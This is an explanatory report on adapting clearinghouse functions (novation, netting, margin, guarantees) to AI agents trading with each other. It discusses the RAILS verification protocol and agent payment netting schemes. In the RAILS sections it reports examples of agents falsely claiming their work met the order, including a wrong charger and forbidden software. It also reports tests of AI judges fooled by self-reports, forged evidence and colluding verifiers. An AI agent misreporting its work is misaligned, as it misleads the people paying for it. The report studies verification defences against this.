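# Central clearing and AI agents: which functions of a derivatives clearinghouse carry over

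## What a clearinghouse does and what AI agents owe one another

A derivatives clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a trade and manages counterparty risk, the risk that one side fails to do what it owes the other. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a share or an interest rate. Months or years can pass between the agreement and the last payment, and each side bears counterparty risk throughout. The clearinghouse becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, which is why it is also called a central counterparty, or CCP. It cancels debts that offset each other, collects collateral from its member firms, and pays the winning side of a trade even when the losing side has gone bankrupt.

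AI agents are AI systems that buy, sell, code, send data or take other actions on behalf of a person or firm, their deployer. Agents have begun to buy data, computing time and services from one another, and these trades also carry counterparty risk whenever one side performs before the other. A hub, meaning any central body that would do some of a clearinghouse's work for agents, might offset their debts, hold collateral or guarantee that each agent gets what it bargained for. How much of this would work depends on what agents owe one another, much of which is not money.

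*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, September 2025) suggested registering agents' wallets, capping their spending and cutting dangerous agents off from payments. The post, on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, was about controlling agents and did not propose a clearinghouse for their debts.

### One trade, from agreement to settlement

In an invented example, a flour mill wants protection against a rise in the price of wheat. It agrees with a grain dealer on a price of $200 a tonne for 100 tonnes in three months' time. Both firms are members of the clearinghouse. The dealer delivers no wheat. If the market price on the last day is above $200, the dealer pays the mill the difference on the 100 tonnes; if it is below, the mill pays the dealer. The agreement removes the mill's uncertainty about the price of wheat, but only to the extent that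 the dealer can pay.

The dependence spreads to more firms when one trades out of its position. *Central Counterparty Clearing*, a Chicago Fed primer (Steigerwald 2013), follows such a chain. Suppose the mill sells an identical contract to a bank. Its two contracts now offset, so the wheat price no longer matters to it as long as both the dealer and the bank perform. If either fails, the mill is left with the other contract and the full risk of the wheat price. The dealer and the bank now bear the price risk, though they may never have heard of each other.

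**Novation** removes the need to judge, or even know, the firm on the other side. Two new contracts on the same terms immediately replace the one between mill and dealer. The clearinghouse sells to the mill in one and buys from the dealer in the other, so mill and dealer have no further claims on each other. Some clearinghouses instead use an open offer, which makes the clearinghouse the counterparty as soon as the two sides agree, so they never have a contract with each other. The choice can matter if a message between the trading platform and the clearinghouse is lost, according to Banque de France's *Central counterparties* (2020), because under novation the guarantee begins only once the clearinghouse has received the trade.

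**Netting** cancels offsetting debts, so firms don't have to carry large debts that mostly cancel or post collateral against them. When the mill sells its contract on, its purchase and sale are both with the clearinghouse, so they cancel. Two firms can also net the trades between them, which is called bilateral netting. In multilateral netting, a clearinghouse does this across all its members. Because it is on one side of every trade, it can combine everything a member has bought and sold into one position, whoever was originally on the other side.

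The clearinghouse has bought as much as it has sold, so it loses nothing when the wheat price moves, as long as everyone pays. If the dealer fails, however, the clearinghouse still owes the mill. It therefore collects **margin**, which is collateral, in two forms. Variation margin keeps unpaid losses from accumulating. If wheat rises from $200 to $210 on the first day, the clearinghouse takes $1,000 from the dealer that evening and passes it to the mill. Initial margin, which both firms post at the outset, covers losses that could arise after a member fails and before the clearinghouse has replaced its trades. Suppose each firm posted $1,500 and the dealer goes bankrupt with wheat at $210. By the time the clearinghouse finds another seller, the price is $222. The clearinghouse covers the resulting $1,200 loss from the dealer's collateral.

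If the price had jumped to $230, the loss would have been $2,000, which is $500 more than the dealer posted. Because losses can be too large or too sudden for margin to cover, members also pay into a **default fund**, which covers a failed member's losses beyond its own collateral. A fixed order called the default waterfall determines whose money is used first. The clearinghouse also gives a **guarantee** that the mill will be paid whatever happens to the dealer, as long as the clearinghouse's resources last. Variation margin has moved the gains and losses every evening, so on the last day only that day's difference remains to be paid, and the clearinghouse returns the initial margin.

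A clearinghouse also vets prospective members before they can trade. The World Federation of Exchanges' *The Role of CCPs* describes checks on their solvency, capital and technical systems, and on the fitness of their directors. If a member later fails, the clearinghouse can hedge the member's contracts, auction them, transfer them to another member or close them out. These steps give it a way to stop the losses that its guarantee obliges it to cover.

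Steigerwald points out that the risk remains, and that much of it is now concentrated in the clearinghouse, which has credit exposure to both sides just as the mill did. Its members may also be its settlement banks or emergency lenders, and they have dealings with each other that the clearinghouse cannot see.

The steps can also be adopted separately, as they were historically. Banque de France distinguishes a clearinghouse in the old sense, which works out net balances, from a central counterparty, which takes over the contracts. A public bank in Venice was clearing bank debts in 1587, and London's banks opened a clearinghouse in 1773. The clearinghouse that the Chicago Board of Trade set up in 1883 called for margin and settled contracts without replacing the parties to them. In France, the nineteenth-century Caisse de Liquidation split each sugar futures contract into two, with itself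 as a party to both. A hub for agents could likewise adopt only some of the steps.

### Which contracts suit clearing

Even among derivatives, not every contract is cleared. The World Federation of Exchanges estimates that 76.9% of interest-rate derivatives now go through a clearinghouse, after more than a decade of government rules, adopted in response to the 2008 financial crisis, that make clearing compulsory for many standard contracts. Contracts suited to clearing have four properties, each of which is necessary for one of the steps above.

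Cleared contracts are standardized. A clearinghouse can cancel the mill's purchase against its sale only because the two contracts are identical in everything except price. The interest-rate contracts that EU rules require to be cleared are also simple. Banque de France describes them as single-currency, free of options, and based on amounts that are constant or change predictably.

Cleared derivatives have a price every day. Without one, the clearinghouse couldn't calculate how much variation margin a dealer owes that day or how much initial margin would be enough.

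When a dealer fails, someone else in the market can take over its contracts, but the clearinghouse needs to find another seller of the same thing quickly. Before requiring clearing for a type of contract, the Bank of England must consider whether the market would remain sufficiently dispersed if a clearing member defaulted, according to a rule in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. Dispersion matters because a market with one large dealer could look liquid until that dealer failed.

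The obligations a clearinghouse handles are payable in money or in something that money can readily buy. Some require a seller to deliver shares or bonds, but these are interchangeable with others of the same issue, so it doesn't matter who supplies them.

EU law turns most of this into a formal test. According to *Article 5 Clearing obligation procedure*, a rulebook page from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the drafters of a clearing requirement must weigh how standard a contract's terms and processes are, how large and liquid its market is, and whether fair and generally accepted prices are available. The list omits payment in money, presumably because the derivatives in question already meet that condition, but it cannot be assumed for agents. Banque de France points out that a central counterparty needs a large initial investment and continuing spending on risk management, so it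 does not suit every market, even where the contracts would qualify.

### Four kinds of obligation

What agents owe one another falls into four kinds: payments, tasks, data or access, and promises about conduct.

A payment is a sum of money, often in a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. A task is work that one agent does for another, such as writing code or checking a contract. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that asks another robot nearby to run an errand and compensates it for its time and energy. An agent can also owe data. In the same scenario, a third agent sells the second a summary of where other robots are, so that the second can tell whether the price it was offered is fair. Access is similar to data, and can be a login, a key to a software service, or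 the right to query a database.

Promises about conduct are duties to behave in a certain way, such as to keep something confidential, delete a file or stay out of an auction. An agent can be paid to make such a promise. Tomašev and colleagues also describe two personal assistants seeking the same holiday accommodation for the same date, where one pays the other to give way. The payment is easy to define, but checking that an agent has held back is harder than inspecting a delivered file.

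Real transactions mix these kinds. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) works through a case in which a risk-monitoring agent notices that some collateral has become volatile and asks a data agent for a price feed. The first agent checks that the seller is on its approved list and that the fee is under its spending cap, pays in stablecoins, and attaches the seller's signed delivery record to its risk report. The payment is one step in this sequence, and most of the others provide evidence about authority and delivery.

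### Who is legally bound

Saying that an agent owes something is shorthand for saying that the person or institution behind it does. In Gong's view, software may carry out the transaction, but that person or institution remains the legal party. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2024), takes a similar approach. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to avoid this attribution. States can add an optional article that covers some unexpected actions. Under it, a buyer who gets a $100 dataset from an agent for one cent may not rely on the sale if the agent's deployer could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept that price and the buyer should have realised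 this.

A model law binds no one until a state enacts it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, expect enactment to take time, and have drafted terms that firms can write into their own contracts in the meantime. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft. One of its two uses is directly relevant to a hub. The operator of an online platform could put the terms into its user agreement, and they would then govern dealings between all the platform's users.

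Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told customers that they could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline argued that the bot was "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. The natural members of a hub would therefore be deployers, who have assets to pledge and can be sued, even if their agents did all the trading.

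### Payment usually comes first

At least for now, AI agents seldom have a debt between them as the mill and the dealer did for three months. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls x402 the most widely deployed payment protocol for agents, but reports that most of the protocol's recorded traffic ran between linked wallets. Under x402, an agent requests an online resource, receives a price, and signs a stablecoin payment to get it.

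According to *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the seller then does the work, the payment goes through on the blockchain, and only after that does the seller release the result. A dishonest or malfunctioning seller can therefore keep the money and send nothing, leaving the buyer with no automatic remedy. The seller also takes some risk, because it starts work before the payment is final. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) also puts payment before fulfilment in its general model, but notes that different parties may handle the stages and that the stages need not be synchronized.

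The claim that most agent payments are made in advance is a somewhat loose inference from x402's lead and its design. Agents also buy through ordinary online checkouts, where a payment processor can reserve the money first, take it later and refund it if necessary. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) consider x402 well suited to data, software tools and model output, where purchases are small and delivery is instant. It is less suited to a plumber's appointment or a freelancer's design, because the sums are larger, cancellations are common, and x402's standard payment schemes have no hold on the money that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. The three work for a company that is building an alternative, so they have an interest in the criticism, but Li and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis from a different design.

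A clearinghouse's guarantee protects a creditor against a debtor who does not pay. An agent that has paid in advance does not need that protection. Its risk is that the data will not arrive or that the code will not work. A program can hold money until a condition is met, as Gong notes, but it cannot verify by itself whether a data service delivered anything of economic value.

### Three agents, A, B and C

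To illustrate the differences, suppose three agents with different deployers, A, B and C, do business on credit. B has supplied data to A, C has supplied computing time to B, and A is halfway through writing code for C. To prepare the data, B received A's customer records, which it has promised to delete.

| Who owes | To whom | What | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | $100 for data | Payment |
| B | C | $80 for computing | Payment |
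| C | A | $90 for code | Payment |
| A | C | The unfinished half of the code | Task |
| B | A | Deletion of A's customer records | Promise about conduct |

A clearinghouse handles payments like these three well because they are all in dollars and run in a circle. Netting would reduce $270 of debts to $20 in payments. The debts exist only because these agents give each other credit. If A had paid B through x402 before receiving the data, and the others had done the same, there would be nothing to net.

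The $90 also depends on A finishing the code. If A never does, C will dispute some or all of the price, and A's net bill could rise from $10 to as much as $100. To set the collateral A should post against this risk, a hub would need to value a half-finished program, and no market quotes a price for one. The program might be worth close to half the agreed price to an agent that can continue A's work, or nothing to an agent that would rather start again. C can probably find a replacement for A, but nobody will know the cost until the replacement has read the code.

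B's promise about the customer records has no daily price, and no other agent can take it over, because only B can delete the copies B holds. If B breaks the promise, a hub could pay A's deployer some money out of collateral, but the records would still be wherever B had left them. A may not find out about the breach for months, if at all.

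## RAILS: a clearinghouse design for agents that does not become their counterparty

If a hub applied novation to the dealings between A, B and C, it would take over all five of their obligations. It would have to finish the code for C and delete the customer records for A, as well as make the three payments. The hub could easily make the payments. It could finish the code only if it could program or hire someone who can, and it could not delete files on B's computers.

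de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a protocol for agents that they call a clearinghouse but that never takes over anyone's obligations. RAILS is a procedure for deciding whether an agent did what it owed, and it sends payment instructions to other systems on the basis of that decision. To see what this design gives up, and why it might be right to, it helps to look more closely at novation.

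### Two contracts in place of one

Novation replaces the contract between buyer and seller with two contracts with the clearinghouse, one for each of them. Assignment transfers a creditor's right to payment but leaves the debtor the same. Novation also changes who owes the debt, so everyone involved has to agree. Otherwise a firm that had chosen a solid debtor could end up with a worse one.

Members of a clearinghouse agree to novation in advance by signing up to its rulebook. LCH's *General Regulations* (2020), the rules of a large London clearinghouse, let a member transfer a contract to another member only if that other member agrees to take it, and do not let a member assign its rights under the contract at all. A hub for agents could also get consent through its rulebook. A deployer would sign once, and novation would then apply to every trade its agent made with another member's agent.

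The bookkeeping is simple. In the wheat trade, the clearinghouse records the mill at +100 tonnes and the dealer at −100. If the mill sells its contract to the bank, the mill goes to 0 and the bank to +100. Every trade adds to one member's position what it subtracts from another's, so the positions of all n members always satisfy

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 0

The clearinghouse holds the opposite of each member's position, and these opposite positions also add up to zero. If the price rises by Δp, it owes each member Δp times that member's position (if the result is negative, the member pays), and these payments add up to zero. A clearinghouse therefore bears no net market risk and is exposed only to a member's default, as Tanega and Savi (2017) say in *Central Clearing Counterparties for OTC-Users*.

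Suppose the dealer defaults. Without its −100, the remaining positions add up to +100, so the clearinghouse's own position becomes −100, the same as the dealer's was. The clearinghouse then owes the bank any further rise in the price of wheat, and no one owes the clearinghouse a payment to offset it.

### What a hub can owe

When a member fails, the clearinghouse has to meet that member's obligations. Novation therefore works only if the clearinghouse can perform them itself or pay someone else to do so. The clearinghouse also needs a reasonable estimate of the cost beforehand to decide how much margin to collect.

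If the hub can do neither, novation leaves the creditor worse off than it would be with no hub. Novation ends the original contract, so the creditor loses its claim on the only party that could perform and is left with a claim on the hub, which can't.

The two new contracts must also continue to offset each other. Suppose A delivers its code to the hub, the hub accepts it, and C rejects it. Nobody has defaulted, but the hub now owes C working code and has no claim on A. To prevent this, both contracts need the same test of acceptable work and the same judge.

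Payments meet these conditions, because one dollar is as good as another and the hub can keep a stock of them.

Some tasks do too. If dozens of agents transcribed recorded calls to a common standard, a hub could hire another when one failed, or run a transcription model itself. But much of what agents do for each other is less uniform. To finish A's code, a replacement would need C's files, permission to change them, and some understanding of what A was trying to do. C may not want to give any of these to an agent the hub chose.

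A hub can replace missing data only if another seller offers it, so it can replace a feed of public share prices but not a dataset that only one company holds. Novation also creates a problem, because its two mirror contracts seem to require the seller to deliver the data to the hub and the hub to deliver it to the buyer, which would leave the hub with a copy of everything. Commodity exchanges have a way to avoid this. Under the *Delivery Facilities and Procedures* rules of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, the clearinghouse gives sellers the names of the buyers who must accept delivery, so the goods need not pass through the clearinghouse. Access is harder to replace than most data, because only the operator of a software service can grant a login to it.

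Promises about conduct, such as B's promise to delete the customer records, almost always fail the test. A promise to stay out of an auction also fails, because nobody can stay out on another bidder's behalf.

### Owing money instead

A hub can still promise money if a task or delivery fails. Derivatives clearinghouses do this even for goods they could buy. If a seller of cattle fails to deliver, the CME clearinghouse only has to pay reasonable damages, up to the difference between the agreed price and the market price on the day. It does not have to supply any cattle. A buyer who agreed to pay $70,000 for cattle that now cost $73,000 would get at most $3,000.

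Under the same rule, if C agreed to pay $90 for A's code and a replacement agent asks $150, the hub would owe C up to $60. With no market price to show whether $150 is reasonable, the hub would have to collect quotes, or A and C would have to agree on a sum at the start. Timing is also a problem. CME normally requires the buyer to report a failed delivery within an hour of the deadline. That works for cattle that don't arrive, but a bug in the code might not be found for weeks.

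Money compensation does not require novation. CPSS-IOSCO, two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, mention in their 2011 draft standards that some markets without a central counterparty have guarantee arrangements. These range from simple insurance to structures comparable to a clearinghouse. A guarantor becomes a second debtor, and the first stays bound. This matters for B's promise to delete, because A's deployer could claim money from the hub and still demand the deletion from B's deployer, or sue for it. Under novation, its only contract would be with the hub. But a guarantee leaves the debts between the original pairs, so the hub cannot simply combine each member's debts into one position.

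Novation would also give buyers less reason to choose a good agent. Tanega and Savi, who oppose compulsory clearing, argue that firms in a bilateral market monitor their counterparties' credit, while a clearinghouse treats all firms as essentially equal and sets collateral according to the product. That may be tolerable for wheat contracts, which are identical whoever sold them, but the quality of code depends on the agent that wrote it. A guarantee that covered the buyer's whole loss would have some of the same effect, but a partial one would still give the buyer a reason to be careful.

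Whichever form the promise takes, the hub must determine whether A failed before it pays C. CME leaves questions of quality to outside graders. Cattle are examined by a US Department of Agriculture grader, whose decision binds everyone, and the exchange accepts no liability if the grader is wrong. Agents' work has no equivalent grader, and RAILS is an attempt to supply one.

### How RAILS reaches a decision

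Before the work starts, the two sides sign a record of the obligation. It sets out the task, what the agent may and may not do, the tests the result must pass, the evidence the agent must produce, and who will judge it. It also sets the minimum level of evidence needed to support a payment. The two sides are bound to each other throughout.

Evidence falls into six classes:

| Class | What it is | Example |
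|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's unverified word | A message that the job is done |
| Signed statement | The agent's word, signed with its cryptographic key | A signed code change |
| Witness | A signed statement by a third party who was present | A reviewer's approval |
| Receipt | A signed record from an outside system with no interest in the result | A log from a hosted testing service |
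| Attestation | A record from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran | A test log produced on protected hardware |
| Proof | A cryptographic or formal proof that a computation was correct | A zero-knowledge proof |

Each class ranks above the ones before it, except that neither witness nor receipt outranks the other, because seeing something happen and recording a transaction establish different things. The agent's signature ranks low because it shows who made the statement but not whether it is true. Evidence that passes through several parties takes the lowest class in that chain, so an attested log the agent copies into its own report counts as a self-report.

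Several verifiers then examine the evidence. A verifier can be a small program that compares two numbers, an AI judge (a language model that decides whether the work meets the obligation) or a person. Each returns a verdict, a degree of confidence and a list of the evidence that it relied on. The default rule for counting the votes is

weight of a verifier = its reliability score × (1 if everything on its list meets the minimum, otherwise 0)

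An AI judge that read both an attested test log and the agent's own report would therefore have no vote where attestation is the minimum required.

This rule depends on honest lists. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan make honesty a condition of admission and propose audits to catch verifiers that break it. This condition is hard for AI judges to meet, because a language model can unintentionally misreport what influenced its answer. A simple precaution would be to show the judge only evidence that meets the minimum.

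A decision becomes final when the evidence meets the minimum, confidence is above a set threshold, no serious disagreement remains between verifiers, and the appeal period has ended. Until then, the payment system must be able to reverse any payment it has made. The standard payment schemes in x402 cannot do this, although de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list x402 among the systems that could carry out RAILS's instructions. They accept that when a payment is instant and irreversible, RAILS can only detect the failure, identify who was at fault and estimate the loss.

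The protocol also includes rules for how much collateral an agent should post, from nothing for small, routine jobs to the full amount for the riskiest. Other institutions would hold the collateral, in escrow or as a bond, and decide how members share losses that exceed it. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan write that a central counterparty combines the authority to decide with a pool of capital, and that RAILS is designed to provide only the authority.

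### The wrong charger

In the paper's example of the procedure, a user asks a shopping agent to replace a laptop charger and allows it to spend up to $60 at approved merchants. The obligation record specifies a 100-watt charger. The agent orders the 65-watt version for $45 from an approved merchant, who ships what the agent ordered.

The purchase passes payment checks because the agent had permission, the price was below the limit, and the merchant did what it agreed to do. An ordinary card dispute wouldn't help the user, because those disputes are about merchants who fail to deliver or deliver the wrong thing.

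Under RAILS, four verifiers check the purchase. The first checks the agent's authority against the card network's credential, which counts as a witness statement, and passes it. The second checks the merchant's receipt and also passes it, since the merchant took payment and shipped the charger. The third fails the purchase because the obligation record calls for 100 watts and an independent product specification lists the charger at 65. The fourth, which interprets the result more loosely, accepts the agent's message that the charger matches the request and passes it. Releasing the money requires evidence at least as strong as a receipt, and the agent's message is weaker than that, so the fourth verifier's pass does not count. The decision is that the agent stayed within its authority but did not do what it was asked. RAILS then instructs the card network to hold the payment and prepare to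 reverse it.

How the votes combine is not quite clear. One pass and one fail from equally reliable verifiers would be a tie under the default rule. The failure presumably prevails because the receipt verifier was only asked whether the charger had been paid for and shipped, but then the outcome depends heavily on how the obligation record divides the questions.

RAILS assigns the fault to the agent, but its remedy of holding the payment hurts the merchant, who shipped the right goods and is owed $45. Someone has to pay the merchant and recover the loss from the agent's deployer, or arrange a return. A clearinghouse with capital could do this immediately, but RAILS leaves it to the card network.

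The example also assumes that the record states the user's wishes correctly. If the shopping agent wrote the record itself and entered 65 watts, every check would pass. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan exclude such errors from their guarantee and suggest that the user review the record before signing.

In a longer example, a coding agent fixes a bug for a $1,500 fee but adds a piece of outside software that the contract forbids. An AI judge accepts the agent's report that all is well, and a human reviewer misses the added software. A simple program that checks the list of added software catches it, and the client keeps $200 of the fee to cover the cost of removing it.

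In both examples, the decisive verifier is a mechanical comparison, which makes them the easiest cases for RAILS, but they may also be the ones that need it least. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede that clearing adds little if a buyer can easily check the work against its own tests, and that some tasks are too subjective to clear automatically. That leaves work that the buyer cannot easily check but for which good outside evidence exists. The charger is arguably an example, since few shoppers would look up the wattage in a manufacturer's specification before the payment went through. It's hard to say how much of agents' business is like this.

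### Nine AI judges

AI judges are the cheapest way to assess work that a mechanical comparison can't, so their reliability matters to any hub that guarantees tasks. In June 2026, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They generated 180 synthetic cases in which an agent reports that it has finished a job and the true quality of the work is known. Each model judged the cases first on its own and then as a verifier inside RAILS.

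When the agent's own report was the only evidence, the judges cleared from 0 to 96.7% of the defective work. Choosing a judge from a reputable developer would not have been enough, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 43.3% and its Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and all three Anthropic judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) cleared no defective work, but they cleared only 41.7 to 50% of the good work. Every judge that cleared more than 70% of the good work also cleared at least 43.3% of the defective work.

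The four were cautious, but they could not tell good jobs from defective ones. In some matched cases, a good job and a defective one came with the same task, fix and wording. No judge cleared the good jobs more often than the defective ones, and the models that refused the defective jobs also refused the good ones. The test was designed to produce this result, since nothing in the reports distinguished the two. A more capable model would do no better without different evidence.

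With better evidence, the judges did well without RAILS. When an attested log named the tests that had failed, all nine caught every defect.

Inside RAILS, none of the nine judges let through any defective work based on a self-report. The test's design guaranteed this result. It required at least attestation, so approvals based on a self-report did not count, and a judge that approved everything would have got the same score. In a separate simulation of jobs worth between $1 and $100,000, no jobs cleared when all of them required attestation. Lowering the minimum for small jobs raised the share cleared to 40.7%, while jobs accounting for 99.9% of the money still needed attestation or better. Some defective small jobs then got through, but they were worth about 1/940 as much as those a permissive judge let through.

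The rule can also exclude useful information. In some cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. RAILS refused to decide these cases because the note fell below the minimum. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the note on its own, caught all but one of the defects, while GPT-5.5 missed half. For a buyer, a refusal is much better than paying for bad work, but an honest seller whose only evidence is informal would get the same refusal.

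de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also ran about 1.23 million synthetic events in which attackers forged evidence, verifiers colluded, or someone tried to lower the agreed minimum. RAILS never issued a payment instruction on evidence below the minimum. They describe this as a check that the program follows its specification, not as a discovery, and they say much the same of their formal proof, which follows immediately from the definition of the voting rule.

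The absence of breaches is weaker evidence than it appears. About 1.1 million of the events involved forged evidence, ranging from crude to very sophisticated. The simulation was set up to catch fewer forgeries as they improved, yet breaches stayed at zero. The breach count therefore seems to measure whether RAILS obeyed the class labels on the evidence, not whether those labels were correct. Collusion between verifiers could also take a while to detect, with a median of about 547 audit rounds at a 2% audit rate and still about 46 at 40%.

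None of these tests used real transactions, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe margin and the taking of bonds as specified but not yet validated at scale. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, the Toronto company developing RAILS. They present the protocol as neutral, but the company plans to release its own reliability score for agents' outputs, which would serve as one of the verifiers, and its own ratings of models, which could affect the weight that other verifiers get. A hub that adopted RAILS would probably want someone else to supply at least one of these.

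### Is this clearing?

RAILS arguably adjudicates rather than clears. The defining feature of a clearinghouse is that it pays when a member doesn't, and RAILS has no money to pay with. The definition of a derivatives clearing organization in Title 7 of the U.S. Code is a useful test, although it was not written for ordinary purchases such as chargers. An organization qualifies if it substitutes its own credit for that of the parties, "through novation or otherwise", if it arranges settlement or netting among many participants, or if it spreads credit risk among them. RAILS does not substitute its credit or spread credit risk. It would also have trouble qualifying on settlement or netting, because it issues instructions one obligation at a time.

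One reply to this objection is that derivatives firms already use many of a clearinghouse's services without a clearinghouse as their counterparty. SwapAgent, a service owned by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which also owns LCH, values each contract, calculates the collateral that each side owes, and combines the payments between them. According to LSEG's product page, *SwapAgent*, trades remain between the two original parties, with no novation and no central management of counterparty risk. LSEG reports 59 members in 17 countries and settlements of more than $700 billion in 2025. Those members evidently find it useful to have a neutral body work out what they owe each other, even though it won't pay if one of them fails.

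The comparison partly supports RAILS. SwapAgent eliminates disputes by acting as the calculation agent for contracts such as interest-rate swaps, whose value follows from market rates and a formula. Two banks that accept the formula have little left to argue about, but two deployers who accept the RAILS voting rule could still disagree about whether a program does what the client wanted, and the verifiers might judge it incorrectly. SwapAgent also reduces the number of payments between two parties, which RAILS does not attempt.

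"Clearinghouse" is therefore a misleading name for RAILS, although a real clearinghouse that guaranteed agents' tasks would need something like RAILS, much as CME needs its cattle graders. The name could lead deployers to think they are protected if the other side goes bankrupt. LSEG's table comparing its services marks SwapAgent as having no central counterparty and no default fund, so a bank that signs up knows it still bears that risk. If A abandoned C's code and A's deployer went bankrupt, RAILS could give C's deployer a signed finding that A was at fault, but C's deployer would get money only if someone else had already collected enough collateral from A's deployer.

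## Circle Gateway, AgentBank and Bajillion: netting payments between agents

RAILS issues payment instructions one obligation at a time, so it would settle the debts between A, B and C with three payments totalling $270. Netting would reduce that total to $20. Three systems now combine agents' payments before settling them. Circle Gateway is a commercial service from Circle, the company that issues the stablecoin USDC, while AgentBank and Bajillion are research designs from November 2026. All three require buyers to deposit money before they spend it, which removes most of the credit that netting normally applies to.

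### Net positions

Suppose agent A owes agent B $100, B owes agent C $80 and C owes A $90. Bilateral netting cannot reduce these debts, because no two agents owe each other money. Multilateral netting subtracts the total each agent owes the others from the total they owe it.

| Agent | Due to it | Owed by it | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $100 | −$10 |
| B | $100 | $80 | +$20 |
| C | $80 | $90 | −$10 |

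In general, if dᵢⱼ is the amount that agent i owes agent j, the net position of agent i is

bᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼᵢ − Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

The positions add up to zero, as they did in the wheat trade. The smallest sum that can settle them is the total of the positive positions, $20. A and C each pay the hub $10, and the hub pays B $20.

The agents could also cancel most of their debts without a hub. The three debts form a loop, and the smallest is $80, so each agent can subtract $80 from what it owes. A then owes B $20 and C owes A $10. That leaves $30 to pay, compared with $20 with a hub, because $10 has to pass from C through A to B. But no agent takes on a new debtor, whereas B would depend on the hub for payment if the hub took over the debts.

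Cancelling loops doesn't reduce the debts in a chain. If C owed A nothing, A would still owe B $100 and B would still owe C $80. A hub could reduce the payments by offsetting what B owes against what B is owed. A would pay the hub $100, and the hub would pay $20 to B and $80 to C, so the agents would pay $100 in total instead of $180.

The choice of method matters most when someone defaults. Suppose C's deployer goes bankrupt before anyone has paid. Without netting, A must still pay B $100 and may recover little of the $90 that C owes it. B still owes $80 to C's bankruptcy estate. If the agents had already cancelled the loop, A would lose at most $10.

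A hub that calculated the net positions without taking over the debts would be $10 short when paying B. It could pass the loss to B, although C never owed B anything, or it could leave C out and recalculate, and A would then have to pay $100 instead of $10. A clearinghouse that had become everyone's counterparty would pay B in full and take the missing $10 from C's margin.

### How much firms' invoices offset

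Invoices give some idea of how much each method can cancel, because firms routinely give each other credit. Romania's economy ministry runs a service that finds loops of unpaid invoices and cancels them. *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula, 2026) applied this method to 133,191 invoices from 2021, worth €19.67 billion, and removed 20.99% of the total. Most of the 11,725 firms had no part in any loop, as only 22.58% belonged to a group in which a chain of debts led from each firm to every other.

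They compared it with Byppay, a method that also works on chains of debts. If A owes B $100 and B owes C $100, under Byppay A pays C directly, so the total owed falls from $200 to $100. Byppay removed 53.87% of the invoice total.

That comparison treated all of a month's invoices as outstanding together, although some may have fallen due before others existed. A follow-up, *Atomic Common-Day Invoice Clearing under Causal Daily Scheduling* (Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula, 2026), processed 749,952 invoices from 2012 to 2023, worth €99.7 billion, day by day. Both methods could combine only invoices outstanding on the same day, without information about later ones. The path-based method removed 48.2%, and loops of up to eight firms removed 43.3%. The studies also differ in the years they cover and in how each method picks the next debts to cancel, so timing may not fully explain why the gap between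 the methods narrowed.

Path-based clearing also changes who pays whom. C expected money from B and now waits for A, which it may know nothing about. Esteva de la Rosa and Madugula assume that everyone consents and that the original debts end only when A pays. Replacing those debts immediately would change C's credit exposure and, as they point out, would require a separate legal and credit analysis. The changed exposure would be a serious drawback among agents whose deployers are strangers, unless a hub guaranteed A's payment.

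### Adding money to the loop

A small amount of outside money can do much of a hub's work. Fleischman and Buchman (2026), in *Deepening the Secondary Market*, compare clearinghouse netting with Cycles, a protocol that cancels debts around loops and leaves any remaining debts with their original parties. Both work for the company developing Cycles. They ask how much debt remains if someone supplies an amount δ to help settle it. For a clearinghouse, the answer is

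N(δ) = max(0, total of the positive net positions − δ)

For Cycles, the remaining debt S(δ) is the original total minus the most that can be discharged by sending payments around loops, including loops that pass through the outside fund. With no outside money, A, B and C are left with N = $20 and S = $30, as before. If a lender supplies $10, C can use it to pay A, and A can pass it to B, so $10 discharges $20 of debt. N and S are then both $10, so the clearinghouse no longer has an advantage.

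Fleischman and Buchman found the same pattern in a network of thousands of Slovenian businesses. Netting had a large advantage when no money was available, but the gap closed quickly as they added money. Unlike a clearinghouse, Cycles leaves the risk of default with the trading partners and has no margin or default fund. Whoever lends C the $10 also needs to be confident of getting it back.

Slovenia has run a national system of this type for about three decades, with specialist lenders taking part. Its records cover 5.88 million debts in 111 monthly rounds between 2016 and 2025. When Fleischman and Buchman removed the lenders, who accounted for 12.8% of the debt submitted, the amount cleared fell by an average of 55.5%. The figure is approximate because they identified lenders by looking for debts in exact multiples of €10,000. Still, the size of the fall suggests that lenders connect many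 otherwise separate chains.

Even with the lenders, the share cleared could be small. In May 2016, firms submitted about €381 million of debt and the system cleared €25.6 million, just under 7%. The Romanian percentages are several times higher, so the saving for agents would depend heavily on who owes whom.

### When a hub handles only some debts

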